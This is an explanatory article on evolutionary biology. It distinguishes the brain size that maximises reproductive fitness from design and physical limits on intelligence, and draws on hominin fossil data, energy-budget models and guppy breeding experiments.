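# Fitness-optimal brain size and the physical limits of intelligence

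## What is the difference between the best brain for reproduction and the most intelligent brain possible?

Scientists have offered two kinds of reason why the human brain is no larger or more capable than it is. The first is that, beyond a certain size, the extra food, time and risk a larger brain requires reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than the extra intelligence increases it. The second is that the laws of physics make a much more intelligent brain impossible. A species can reach the brain size that is best for reproduction and still be far below the physical limit on intelligence. Writers often switch between the two explanations because both rest on the same facts about brain tissue's high energy use and the slowness of nerve fibres, and both would explain why a brain has stopped growing.

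### Selection, fitness and local optima

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more offspring become more common over generations. An animal's fitness is its expected reproductive success. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), an essay on whether medicine can improve on evolved bodies, describes fitness as the expected lifetime number of surviving offspring, though this count is sometimes misleading, for instance when an animal's genes also spread through its relatives. Selection favors intelligence, the ability to solve a wide range of problems, only to the extent that it helps an animal leave more descendants, for example by finding food in a bad season or avoiding predators.

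A larger brain can also reduce the number of descendants an animal leaves. Brain tissue uses more energy than most other tissues in the body, and it is damaged if its energy supply is interrupted. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) report in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* that large-brained mammals and birds grow up more slowly, breed later and breed less often than their small-brained relatives. The anthropologists Isler and van Schaik write in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that selection can favour a larger brain only if the gains in fitness from the enlargement exceed the losses.

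Variants with slightly larger brains spread as long as the extra volume adds more offspring than it loses. Let B(V) be the number of offspring gained from having a brain of volume V, and C(V) the number lost. Brains stop evolving to be larger when B′(V) = C′(V), where a small increase in volume would lose as many offspring as it adds. Economists call this a marginal condition. The total gain from the brain at that point may be far greater than the total loss.

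"Cost" here has to mean the effect on fitness over a whole life, which can be hard to see. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, a mathematical model of the human lineage, the energy the brain burns has no direct effect on fitness. It affects fitness through growth and development, and at some ages the overall effect is beneficial.

Selection also works by small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design might be better. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the human appendix as a possible case. An animal born without one might do better, but a smaller appendix raises the risk of appendicitis, so selection may be unable to remove it gradually. Biologists disagree about how often traits reach even a local optimum. Philosophers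 of biology call the view that most traits do "empirical" adaptationism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Selection therefore pushes a brain towards the nearest locally optimal size, but may not have reached it.

### Three ceilings

A brain processes information with neurons, cells that receive signals and pass them on. Each neuron sends its signal down an axon, a fibre that can be very short or cross the whole brain, and passes it to other cells at contact points called synapses. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the connections between neurons. White matter consists mostly of long axons insulated with myelin, a fatty substance that speeds up the signal. White matter makes up a larger share of larger brains. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) puts it at 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a very small monkey, and about 35% in humans. This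 is one reason to expect that doubling a brain's volume would less than double what it can do.

"The limit of the brain" can then refer to at least three things:

- The fitness optimum is the brain size at which the reproductive benefit of slightly more brain equals its reproductive cost.
- The design ceiling is the greatest processing ability that a species could reach by enlarging or adjusting a brain built of neurons on its present body plan.
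- The physical limit is the greatest processing ability that the laws of physics allow any arrangement of matter with a given amount of energy, space and time.

The fitness optimum is a size, while the design ceiling and the physical limit are abilities, so the comparison must use the ability of a brain of optimal size. That ability cannot exceed the design ceiling. The design ceiling, in turn, cannot exceed the physical limit for the same energy, space and time, because a brain of neurons is just one possible arrangement of matter. The definitions do not determine how wide the gaps are. Bostrom and colleagues note, for example, that evolution could probably never have produced silicon chips to assist neurons, however useful such chips might have been. The physical limit also depends on how much energy, space and time are available. Hofman puts the human brain at about 15 watts in a cavity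 of roughly 1,500 cubic centimetres, and a limit calculated for that budget would not hold for a larger one.

Authors sometimes make claims about a broader ceiling than the one their evidence concerns. Hofman estimates that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres. This is an estimate of the design ceiling, since it explicitly assumes "constant design". Yet in the introduction to the same article, Hofman makes the much broader claim that human evolution has nearly reached "the limits of biological intelligence".

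Hofman also argues that heat, energy supply and the difficulty of birth are unlikely to limit the size of the human brain, partly because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more blood. This may well be true of the design ceiling, but energy could still matter at the fitness optimum, because a body that could feed a larger brain might raise fewer young by doing so.

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), the engineers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick claimed only that humans may be near the pinnacle of intelligence achievable with "current cellular carbon technology". They contrasted the brain with silicon computers, whose capability was still growing fast. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a Scientific American article by the science writer Douglas Fox, argues more broadly that the laws of physics may well stop the human brain from evolving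 to become ever more intelligent. Most of its evidence concerns neurons, and so bears on the most intelligent brain possible. In the article, Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and thinks diminishing returns are more likely. Diminishing returns are enough to produce a fitness optimum if greater ability also has reproductive drawbacks, but they don't determine how much more ability is possible beyond that optimum.

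Press coverage can widen the claim further. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* reported an argument by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig about trade-offs, in which improving one trait worsens another. It presented the argument as a warning that there are "limits on how smart humans can get". A trade-off can explain why selection stopped where it did, but it is weak evidence that nothing smarter could exist. People make the same leap in debates on artificial intelligence.

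### An invented example

A toy calculation makes the gap between the fitness optimum and the design ceiling easier to see. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that an animal's ability equals the square root of its brain volume in litres, up to 3.5 litres, and stays flat beyond that. The square root builds in diminishing returns, and the flat stretch is the design ceiling. Suppose also that each unit of ability adds 10 units of fitness and each litre of brain subtracts 4.2:

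fitness = 10 × ability − 4.2 × volume

Below 3.5 litres, slightly more brain adds benefit at a rate of 5/√V per litre and cost at a rate of 4.2 per litre. The rates are equal when √V = 5/4.2, or about 1.19, which gives a volume of about 1.42 litres. (The figure of 4.2 makes the answer land near the size of a human brain, and has no other merit.)

| Brain volume (litres) | Ability | Benefit | Cost | Fitness |
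|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 4.20 | 5.80 |
| 1.42 | 1.19 | 11.90 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| 2.00 | 1.41 | 14.14 | 8.40 | 5.74 |
| 3.50 | 1.87 | 18.71 | 14.70 | 4.01 |
| 5.00 | 1.87 | 18.71 | 21.00 | −2.29 |

Selection favours an animal with an ability of 1.19, although the same brain design could reach 1.87 at a volume of 3.5 litres. An animal with that larger brain would have about a third less fitness than the one selection favours. The table does not show the physical limit of intelligence, because the curve describes only one kind of brain and another arrangement of matter would have a different curve.

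The shortfall does not depend much on the particular numbers. Suppose that brain tissue helps reproduction only by raising ability, and that ability rises smoothly to a peak as the brain grows. At the peak, a little more brain adds no benefit but still needs upkeep. An animal with a slightly smaller brain loses almost no ability and needs less upkeep, so it leaves more offspring. If the benefit is b(A(V)), where A is ability and V is brain volume, and C(V) is the burden of upkeep, selection stops enlarging the brain when b′(A) × A′(V) = C′(V). Because C′(V) is positive, A′(V) must be positive too, which means that ability is still rising where selection stops. The exception is an abrupt corner like the one at 3.5 litres, where the optimum can be exactly at the ceiling.

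So if extra brain tissue has any drawback for reproduction, the best brain for reproduction will generally be less intelligent than the most intelligent brain possible. The marginal condition doesn't determine the size of this gap, which has to be estimated from evidence.

### What happens when energy gets cheaper

Halving the fitness penalty in the example to 2.1 per litre would raise the optimum to about 5.67 litres if ability kept following the square root. But ability stops rising at 3.5 litres, so the optimum is only 3.5 litres. Halving the penalty again, to 1.05, would not change this optimum.

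This suggests a test. A brain should grow when energy becomes easier to obtain if its energy needs limit its size, but not if a design ceiling does. The economist Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, includes the energy limit in a model of population growth. In this model, average brain size rises over time when the cognitive advantage of a larger brain outweighs the disadvantage of its higher energy use, and better hunting and gathering can help start this increase.

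Heldstab and colleagues have collected many comparisons between species that serve as rough versions of the test. Across 1,104 mammal species, hibernators, which go for months with little or no food, have smaller brains for their body size than relatives that stay active. Migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones, and brain size decreases with migration distance. Species that eat fruit, insects or meat tend to have larger brains than species that graze or browse. Among mammals, larger brains are correlated with help from fathers in raising the young, but not with help from other group members, which is less dependable.

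This evidence favours the view that many vertebrate brains stay at their present size more because of the resources a larger brain would need than because of any limit on brain design. Some of the individual cases are weaker evidence than the overall pattern. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, point out that the link between fruit-eating and brain size across mammals disappears after controlling for social group size. They also note that marmosets and tamarins, whose males help rear the young, have smaller brains than expected, which fits poorly with the finding about fathers. Hibernation probably mixes two effects, since an animal that sleeps through the winter may also have less use for intelligence.

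Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Isler and van Schaik found that resting metabolic rate accounts for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates, but they concede that causation could run in either direction. Even a clear result in marmosets or bats would be weak evidence about a limit that, if it exists, constrains only very large brains.

The test is also more informative when the brain grows than when it doesn't. If a brain grows after the demands of supporting it fall, and ability grows with it, no design ceiling was holding it at the old size. If it doesn't grow, a design ceiling is only one possible reason. Dunbar and Shultz argue that for a large brain to evolve, an animal must not only meet its demands but also have a compelling use for it. Suppose, in the invented example, that ability above 1.19 brings no further offspring. The brain then stays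 at 1.42 litres however plentiful energy becomes, and remains just as far below the design ceiling.

Isler and van Schaik suggest that most animals might gain from being smarter if it had no drawbacks. Lemurs offer some support for this. They seem to face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains, so a difference in need does not obviously explain the gap. The question seems hard to settle in general, and the answer may well differ between lineages.

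Evolution also takes time. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation in which a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand of the population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is about 230,000 years, so a species whose food became plentiful only recently may not have evolved larger brains yet. Even with plentiful food, the danger of large heads at birth may limit brain size. A local optimum could also block growth if several changes had to happen at once before a larger brain raised fitness.

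### Brain size and intelligence

The invented example made ability depend on volume alone. In real brains, volume is only a proxy for intelligence, and its accuracy depends on which animals are compared. Heldstab and colleagues accept it as a usable proxy across species, and among primates overall brain size predicts performance on a variety of cognitive tests. Bostrom and colleagues quote a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability among humans. Squaring that gives 0.16, so brain size is associated with only about a sixth of the variation in ability.

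Brain size can fail completely as a proxy for intelligence between distant species. A cow's brain is well over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but according to Scientific American, the cow is no smarter. Some of the extra brain probably runs the cow's larger body, which has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. Part of the size difference also comes from how tightly the cells pack together. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, whereas in primates most of them stay small. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, while a similar doubling in rodents adds only 60% more neurons. Scaling rules worked out by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues imply that a rodent with the human total of 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with about 1.4 kilograms for a human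 brain.

A brain can therefore gain ability without gaining volume, through denser packing, faster axons or a better arrangement of connections. This creates a second distinction, between the largest useful brain and the most intelligent one possible. Even if we knew exactly the volume beyond which further growth stops helping, we would not know how intelligent a brain of that volume could be, because that depends on what fills the volume and how it is organised.

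Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence by how much stored memory a system can compare with incoming signals in a given time, and they explicitly leave out whether it uses smart algorithms to choose its response. By this definition, two brains that make the same number of comparisons per second are equally intelligent even if only one can solve a new problem. A limit on comparisons per second might therefore be a real limit on processing speed, but not necessarily on the ability to solve new problems.

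Evolutionary models have a similar problem. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a model in which brains evolve to store useful knowledge, combines size, complexity and organisation into one variable called "size". This makes the mathematics manageable, but the model's predictions about "size" are not necessarily predictions about skull volume. It also complicates the test of what happens when energy is more plentiful, because a brain with more energy might use it for denser or more active tissue without growing.

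## Why did human brains stop growing?

Fossil skulls preserve a brain's volume but very little of its wiring, so the record of human brain evolution is mostly a record of size. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-evaluates 193 fossils of hominins, the group made up of humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. It finds that brain volumes stayed near or below 500 cubic centimetres (cc), only slightly above those of living great apes, until about two million years ago. Brains in our genus, *Homo*, then grew to about three times that volume.

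### The rise and the plateau

*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) gives average volumes for 16 extinct hominins. Eight of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Species | Average age of fossils (years) | Average volume (cc) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 million | 457 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.8 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 960,000 | 949 | 29 |
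| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 290,000 | 1,282 | 9 |
| Neanderthals | 80,000 | 1,410 | 21 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 40,000 | 1,469 | 71 |
| *Homo naledi* | 270,000 | 545 | 3 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 390,000 | 417 | 1 |

Several of these averages come from fewer than ten skulls, and fossil collections rarely contain equal numbers of men and women. Small differences between species are therefore unreliable, but the overall rise in brain size is clear.

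The growth in brain size was not universal in the genus *Homo*, however. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about 1.1 metres tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, survived until about 50,000 years ago (Barras 2024, *The big brain teaser*). Its brain was about the size expected for its body, based on the rest of the genus. The fitness optimum evidently depends on a species' body and way of life.

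*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the growth in hominin brain size happened within species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages. For example, the brains of early *Homo erectus* were as small as 550 cc, and brain size had roughly doubled by the time the species disappeared. So for long periods, hominin populations had enough inherited variation in brain size for selection to work on.

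Brain growth seems to have stopped in our own species. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*, reports an analysis by Jeffrey Stibel of about 800 skull measurements, grouped into 100,000-year periods. He found that brain growth slowed after about 300,000 years ago and that brain size peaked about 100,000 years ago. Only 99 of the skulls belonged to other members of *Homo*, compared with 690 from modern humans, so there is much less evidence for the long rise than for the plateau.

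Other researchers date the peak differently. Barras describes an analysis by the anthropologist Gerhard Weber in which brains reached 1,500 cc only about 50,000 years ago. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) found no trend in brain size among 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago, with an average of 1,458 cc. With so few skulls from such a long period, the estimated date of the peak may be mostly noise.

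### Have brains shrunk recently?

Researchers disagree more sharply about the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,700 years ago. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled 987 skulls spanning almost ten million years and fitted a line whose bends were located by the data. One bend, about 3,000 years ago, marked the start of a decline in brain size. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, so each person needed a smaller brain. They compared this with ants, whose brains vary with the division of labour in the colony.

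Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the sample could not support such a precise date. Of the 987 skulls, 578 fell in the most recent 100-year category, while only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which adopted farming at different times. They then restricted the data to modern humans and replaced individual skulls with averages for each century. They found no significant change in the trend over either the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000, and concluded that human brain size had been stable throughout.

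In their 2023 reply, DeSilva and colleagues pointed out that averaging by century gives a single skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also listed 19 earlier studies that had found declines, which averaged 8.5%. A simpler comparison also showed a decline, with the Pleistocene skulls (those from before the Holocene) averaging 1,458 cc and an independent collection of 5,288 recent skulls averaging 1,349 cc. They put the drop at 100 to 150 cc, depending on the modern sample.

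This comparison is good evidence that recent skulls are smaller than the surviving older ones, but it doesn't show when the change happened. It also exaggerates the difference if the fossil sample contains too many men. A modest decline still seems likely.

A design ceiling can stop brains from growing but cannot make them shrink, so a decline would need another cause. Bodies also became smaller in the Holocene, which would explain part of the decline, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes a larger reduction than this would produce. Both sides of the dispute agree that human brains have not grown for about 300,000 years.

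### Energy, growth and late reproduction

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% to 25% of its energy, according to *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). The brain uses 8% to 10% of the body's energy in other primates and 3% to 5% in most other mammals. Physiologists can measure the brain's energy use by comparing the oxygen in the blood entering and leaving it.

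An adult needs little extra energy to maintain a slightly larger brain. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* uses a maintenance figure of 313 megajoules per kilogram of brain per year, about ten times the figure for ordinary body tissue. An extra 100 grams would therefore need about 31 megajoules a year, or 20 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a teaspoon of honey. This hardly matters in a good season. But the body cannot cut the brain's energy supply during a famine as it can for some other organs, so the extra need remains.

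The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) used scans of the brain's glucose uptake and volume at different ages to estimate that its glucose use equals about half of the body's resting energy use at birth and about two thirds around age five. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the age when their brains use the most glucose, which suggests that the brain takes energy that would otherwise go into growth. The timing alone can't prove this, since a long childhood might also be useful for learning.

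Slow growth has its own dangers. As McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes, it keeps children smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size at two to five years. Older studies put humans at 90% to 100% of adult size by five to seven, while more recent scans put the peak at about twelve, according to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

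Late maturity also means that fewer animals live long enough to breed. If 2% of young females died each year (an invented figure), almost a tenth of the potential mothers would die during a five-year delay in first birth. A larger brain can make up for this if it helps the animal live longer. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that larger-brained mammals and birds are better at avoiding predators, and that most of them have longer maximum lifespans.

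### Childbirth

A human baby's head fits tightly in its mother's pelvis. The traditional explanation is that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient, so babies must be born early, while their heads are still small enough. The Association for Psychological Science repeated a version of this explanation in its report on Hills and Hertwig's work, naming the pelvis as one limit on a baby's brain size.

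The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) challenged this explanation, arguing that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother's metabolism can supply. Human pregnancies are not unusually short for a primate of our size, and the researchers found little evidence that a somewhat wider pelvis would make walking much less efficient. On this account, the tight fit may result from the baby's growth and the mother's energy supply, and the pelvis need not determine when birth happens.

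Both explanations concern brain size at birth, but most human brain growth happens afterwards. A species could in principle evolve a larger adult brain by growing it for longer after birth, without changing the newborn's head, though its young would then need more years of feeding and protection. Difficult births endanger mothers and babies, so they affect the fitness-optimal brain size, but they are weak evidence for a fixed maximum adult size.

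### How animals pay for larger brains

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that humans have very large brains but a resting metabolism about as high as one would expect for a mammal of their size. Some other organ must therefore be using less energy, and they proposed that it was the gut, which is unusually small in humans. According to their expensive-tissue hypothesis, richer, more digestible food allowed our ancestors to manage with smaller guts, which freed energy for the brain. Cooking may have helped, because it makes food easier to digest.

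The evidence does not support the hypothesis of a trade-off between gut and brain size as a general rule in mammals. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler (2011) compared the organs of 100 mammal species and found that, once they excluded body fat, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. The trade-off could still have happened in the human lineage, but it is hard to test in a single lineage. Humans also use more energy in total than other apes do, so the brain's energy probably came partly from this larger total.

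Under Isler and van Schaik's broader expensive-brain hypothesis (2009), an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. A species that can do neither keeps a small brain, however useful a larger one would be. This would explain why species with similar mental demands often have brains of very different sizes.

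van Schaik and colleagues add a problem of timing, which they call bootstrapping. A young animal has to supply its brain with energy for years before the brain is good enough to help it find food. The larger the brain, the longer and deeper this energy deficit. Parents can cover it with eggs, milk, food or warmth.

Several patterns fit this idea. Mammals and birds, which invest heavily in their young, have brains about ten times as large as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles of similar body size. Among birds, species that feed their chicks in the nest grow larger adult brains than species whose chicks feed themselves from hatching. Across vertebrates, brain growth tends to slow sharply when parental support ends.

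The last pattern is the most informative because it links brain growth to a particular change in the energy supply. However, parents may have evolved to stop feeding their young once the brain is nearly complete, which would also explain the pattern. Still, the evidence as a whole makes brain size hard to explain by brain design alone. It supports a fitness-optimal size that changes with the family's ability to feed its young.

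### Calculating the best brain size

None of these hypotheses predicts a brain size in kilograms, but the mathematical model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) does. It describes a population of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age, a female divides the energy available for growth among the three. Her brain learns and remembers skills for obtaining food, her reproductive tissue produces offspring, and a larger body gives her a larger energy budget. The model calculates the growth schedule that gives her the most offspring over her lifetime, given the schedules that other females follow.

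In adulthood her skill stops rising when the energy her brain devotes to skills is just enough to maintain what she already knows:

skill = (share of brain energy used for skills × upkeep per kilogram × brain mass) ÷ upkeep per unit of memory

In the model, a 1.276-kilogram brain uses 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, and half of that energy goes to skills. At 50 megajoules per terabyte per year, this supports about 4 terabytes of skill (González-Forero and Gardner report 3.92). Doubling the brain's size doubles its skill, with no upper limit. Brains in the model stop growing because extra skill brings in less and less extra energy.

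In the model, the brain size that evolves depends on how females obtain food. Brains and bodies of human size evolved when about 60% of foraging situations involved working alone against nature, 30% cooperating against nature, 10% competing in pairs against other pairs, and 0% competing with another individual. This outcome also required weakly diminishing returns to learning, meaning that a skilled forager still gained a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might keep returns from diminishing quickly, by giving skilled people more to learn from others.

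The brain size that maximizes fitness depends on how much individuals cooperate and compete. More cooperation makes brains smaller, because each female can rely on her partner's skill. Competition between individuals can produce larger brains, but in bodies smaller than ours. If competition is too frequent, energy becomes so hard to obtain that growing a brain no longer improves fitness, and females reproduce early instead.

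The close match to human brain size is not a demanding test of the model, because three parameters were fitted to two observations, adult brain size and adult body size. The later version of the model has 26 parameters. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that 12 come directly from measurements, while five were adjusted by hand to match human development. The three fitted parameters set the mix of situations. The model does better on the timing of childhood and adolescence, although the hand adjustments helped there too. Its most useful result is that brain growth can stop at human size without any limit on what a larger brain could do.

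The 2024 successor models evolution step by step instead of assuming that evolution has already reached the best growth schedule. From ancestors with australopithecine-sized brains, it reaches human brain size in about 250 steps, or about 2.8 million years if each step takes 11,500 years. The result depends on the starting point, because under the human mix of situations, ancestors with small bodies can lose their large brains altogether.

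In this version, selection never acts directly on brain size, because survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brains evolve to be larger because the genetic changes that increase follicle numbers later in life also enlarge the brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility. But the assumptions guarantee part of this result, since with survival held constant, greater intelligence cannot help a female escape predators.

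In the successor model, evolution can stop at a brain size a little above the fitness optimum. A slightly smaller brain would then raise fitness, but it does not evolve because genes control how energy is allocated at each age, not brain size itself. The model also predicts a small late decline of about 20 grams, but places it some 180,000 years ago, far earlier than the Holocene decline that DeSilva and colleagues describe.

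### Trade-offs within the mind

A larger or more active brain might also have mental drawbacks. Hills and Hertwig (2011) argued that many mental abilities work best at an intermediate level. Stimulants such as Ritalin often help people who have trouble concentrating, but can make others perform worse. Concentrating harder on one thing is not always better, because a driver has to concentrate on the road and still notice a child stepping off the pavement. A stronger memory is not always better either, since people with post-traumatic stress disorder cannot stop remembering an event they would be better off forgetting.

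These examples suggest that the settings of the human mind may be near a local optimum. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence. A drug changes the settings of an existing brain without giving it more neurons or better connections. A more capable mind might also be able to concentrate when that helps and stop when it doesn't. Hills's conclusion that there will probably never be a "supermind" goes well beyond this evidence.

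### Is the present size a fitness optimum?

The present human body plan can clearly support brains well above the average size, and the people who have them may be the best evidence that human brains stopped growing before they reached the limit of that body plan. DeSilva and colleagues estimate that brain capacity today averages 1,328 cc worldwide, with a standard deviation of 145 cc. If capacities follow a bell curve, about 3% of people have more than 1,600 cc. Some Neanderthals had over 1,700 cc.

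Brain size correlates modestly with cognitive ability among living people, so larger brains seem to be slightly more capable. We would expect this if selection had stopped enlarging the brain at a point where a larger one would still have increased ability. The correlation is only suggestive, because good childhood nutrition could increase both.

Some evidence suggests that brains grew when they became easier to support. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* (2025) reports a marked increase in skull volumes after 400,000 years ago, around when hearths became widespread at high latitudes. Fire provided warmth, cooked food and a longer working day. Stibel found that during the last 100,000 years brains were larger in glacial periods than in warm ones, and suggests that heat made large brains harder to sustain. Both findings are correlations in time,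 and many other things changed over the same periods.

No direct measurement shows that the present size of the human brain is a fitness optimum. That would require knowing how many surviving children people with slightly larger and slightly smaller brains had under the conditions in which the plateau arose, and nobody can collect those data for the Pleistocene. Breeding experiments can measure such effects directly in other animals, but not in humans.

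The optimal brain size may also have changed repeatedly. If cold periods favoured larger brains and warm periods smaller ones, average brain size over 100,000 years could look flat even though selection was always acting on it. A flat record would then show that these pressures roughly cancelled out, but not that brains were at the optimal size at any particular time.

Culture might also explain the plateau. Stibel argues that people came to rely on tools, language and shared knowledge for work their brains had once done. But culture can also favor larger brains by giving people more to learn, as González-Forero and Gardner suggest. Without independent evidence about which effect was stronger at a given time, culture can explain growth, stasis and decline equally well.

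It is also possible that larger brains would have been better but the necessary mutations never appeared. This seems unlikely for size alone. Three hundred thousand years is about 12,000 human generations, which is enough for even a slightly helpful mutation to become common, according to the calculation that Bostrom and colleagues cite. Earlier hominins had enough variation to double their brain size within a species, and brain size still varies widely among people today. A lack of mutations could more plausibly have prevented changes in how the brain is organised. A better arrangement of connections might have required several rare mutations at once, and we can't tell whether such an arrangement was possible from the fact that skull size stayed the same for 300,000 years.

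## What happens when animals are bred or engineered for bigger or better brains?

Biologists directly test how a better brain affects an animal's fitness by breeding each generation from the animals that have the largest brains or learn best. If a species is already at its design ceiling, this breeding should not raise ability. If it is at a fitness optimum below that ceiling, ability should rise while survival or fertility falls. Telling these outcomes apart requires a comparison with ordinary animals, which several of the best-known experiments lack.

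### Guppies with larger brains

The largest set of experiments uses Trinidadian guppies, small freshwater fish that begin to mature at about six weeks. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes the breeding scheme. Researchers can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They compared the parents' brain weights with the weights expected for fish of their length. From 75 pairs, they bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their size, and a small-brained line from the offspring of the 15 with the smallest. They did this in three separate populations because a single line can change by chance.

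Brain size responded quickly. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 7.7% heavier for their body size in males and 9.0% heavier in females, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. By the fifth generation, the gap in relative brain size was 15.4%. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*, add that the larger brains had 11.9% more neurons.

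In the first learning test, fish found food beside a card with either two or four symbols, and the researchers later showed them both cards without food to see which they approached. Large-brained females chose the correct card more reliably than small-brained females, but males showed no difference. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this demonstrated better learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, for example, and so had fewer chances to connect the card with food. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish received no other food and all ate every day. Untrained fish from the same lines also showed no significant preference for either number. These replies answer the specific objections well, but one test of one skill was still a narrow basis for a claim about intelligence.

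Large-brained males did no better than small-brained males in the number test, perhaps because male guppies care more about mates than about food. Kotrschal and colleagues therefore put 36 males, one at a time, in a metre-long maze with two dead ends and a receptive female at the far end. Each male swam the maze once a day for two weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first day, but over the last three days large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and small-brained males 86. Swimming speed probably does not explain the difference, since a guppy swimming steadily along the shortest path would need only about 8 seconds. The evidence that large-brained males learned faster is not overwhelming, however, because the difference in learning rate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064) when the researchers left out the first day.

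In a harder task, Boussard and colleagues trained 96 females to push aside a red or a yellow disc for food, then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. Large-brained and small-brained fish learned the first colour equally well. After most switches, large-brained fish made more mistakes on the first trial. This suggests better memory, because a fish that remembers the old rule should follow it until it discovers the switch. The large-brained fish caught up with the small-brained fish by the last day. Boussard and colleagues interpret this as faster learning, but part of the steeper improvement must come from the worse start.

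Neither group learned that the colours would keep switching. An animal that understood this would adapt faster after each switch, but both groups got worse and ended up choosing correctly only 63% to 68% of the time. So having about 12% more neurons seems to have improved the fish's memory without giving them a new kind of learning.

Some abilities may not depend on brain size at all. De Meester, Brimaud and colleagues (2025) found that guppies do not need large brains to tell familiar fish apart, an ability often thought to need one (*Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*). Selection for one part of the brain has also had mixed results. In one programme, researchers bred guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon, a forebrain region important for learning. Fish from the large-telencephalon lines found hidden food in 60% of trials, compared with 49% for the small-telencephalon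 lines. But *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* found no difference in cognition between groups of third-generation females from such a programme. The groups did not differ in forebrain size either, so this was a weak test of what a larger forebrain does.

### What the larger brains cost

In the original 2013 experiment, large-brained males had guts about 20% smaller than small-brained males did, while the difference in females was about 8%. Large-brained fish also had about 19% fewer offspring. If this applied to every brood, a large-brained female would need about 23% more broods than a small-brained one to produce as many offspring.

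The smaller guts fit the trade-off between gut and brain size that Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed for human evolution. Aiello welcomed further experiments, especially on mice, but said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". Navarrete and colleagues' comparison of 100 mammals suggests that other species may make different trade-offs for a large brain.

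Larger brains also came with shorter lives. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies alone in tanks, with plenty of food and no predators, until the fish died. Large-brained guppies lived for 1,044 days on average, about 18% less than the 1,274 days of small-brained guppies. Earlier work on the same breeding lines had found that large-brained fish grew more slowly when young and had a weaker innate immune response, the body's first defence against infection. Large-brained guppies did not eat more, so they may have diverted energy to their brains from maintaining the rest of the body. Kotrschal and colleagues had not measured metabolic rate, which would help to test this.

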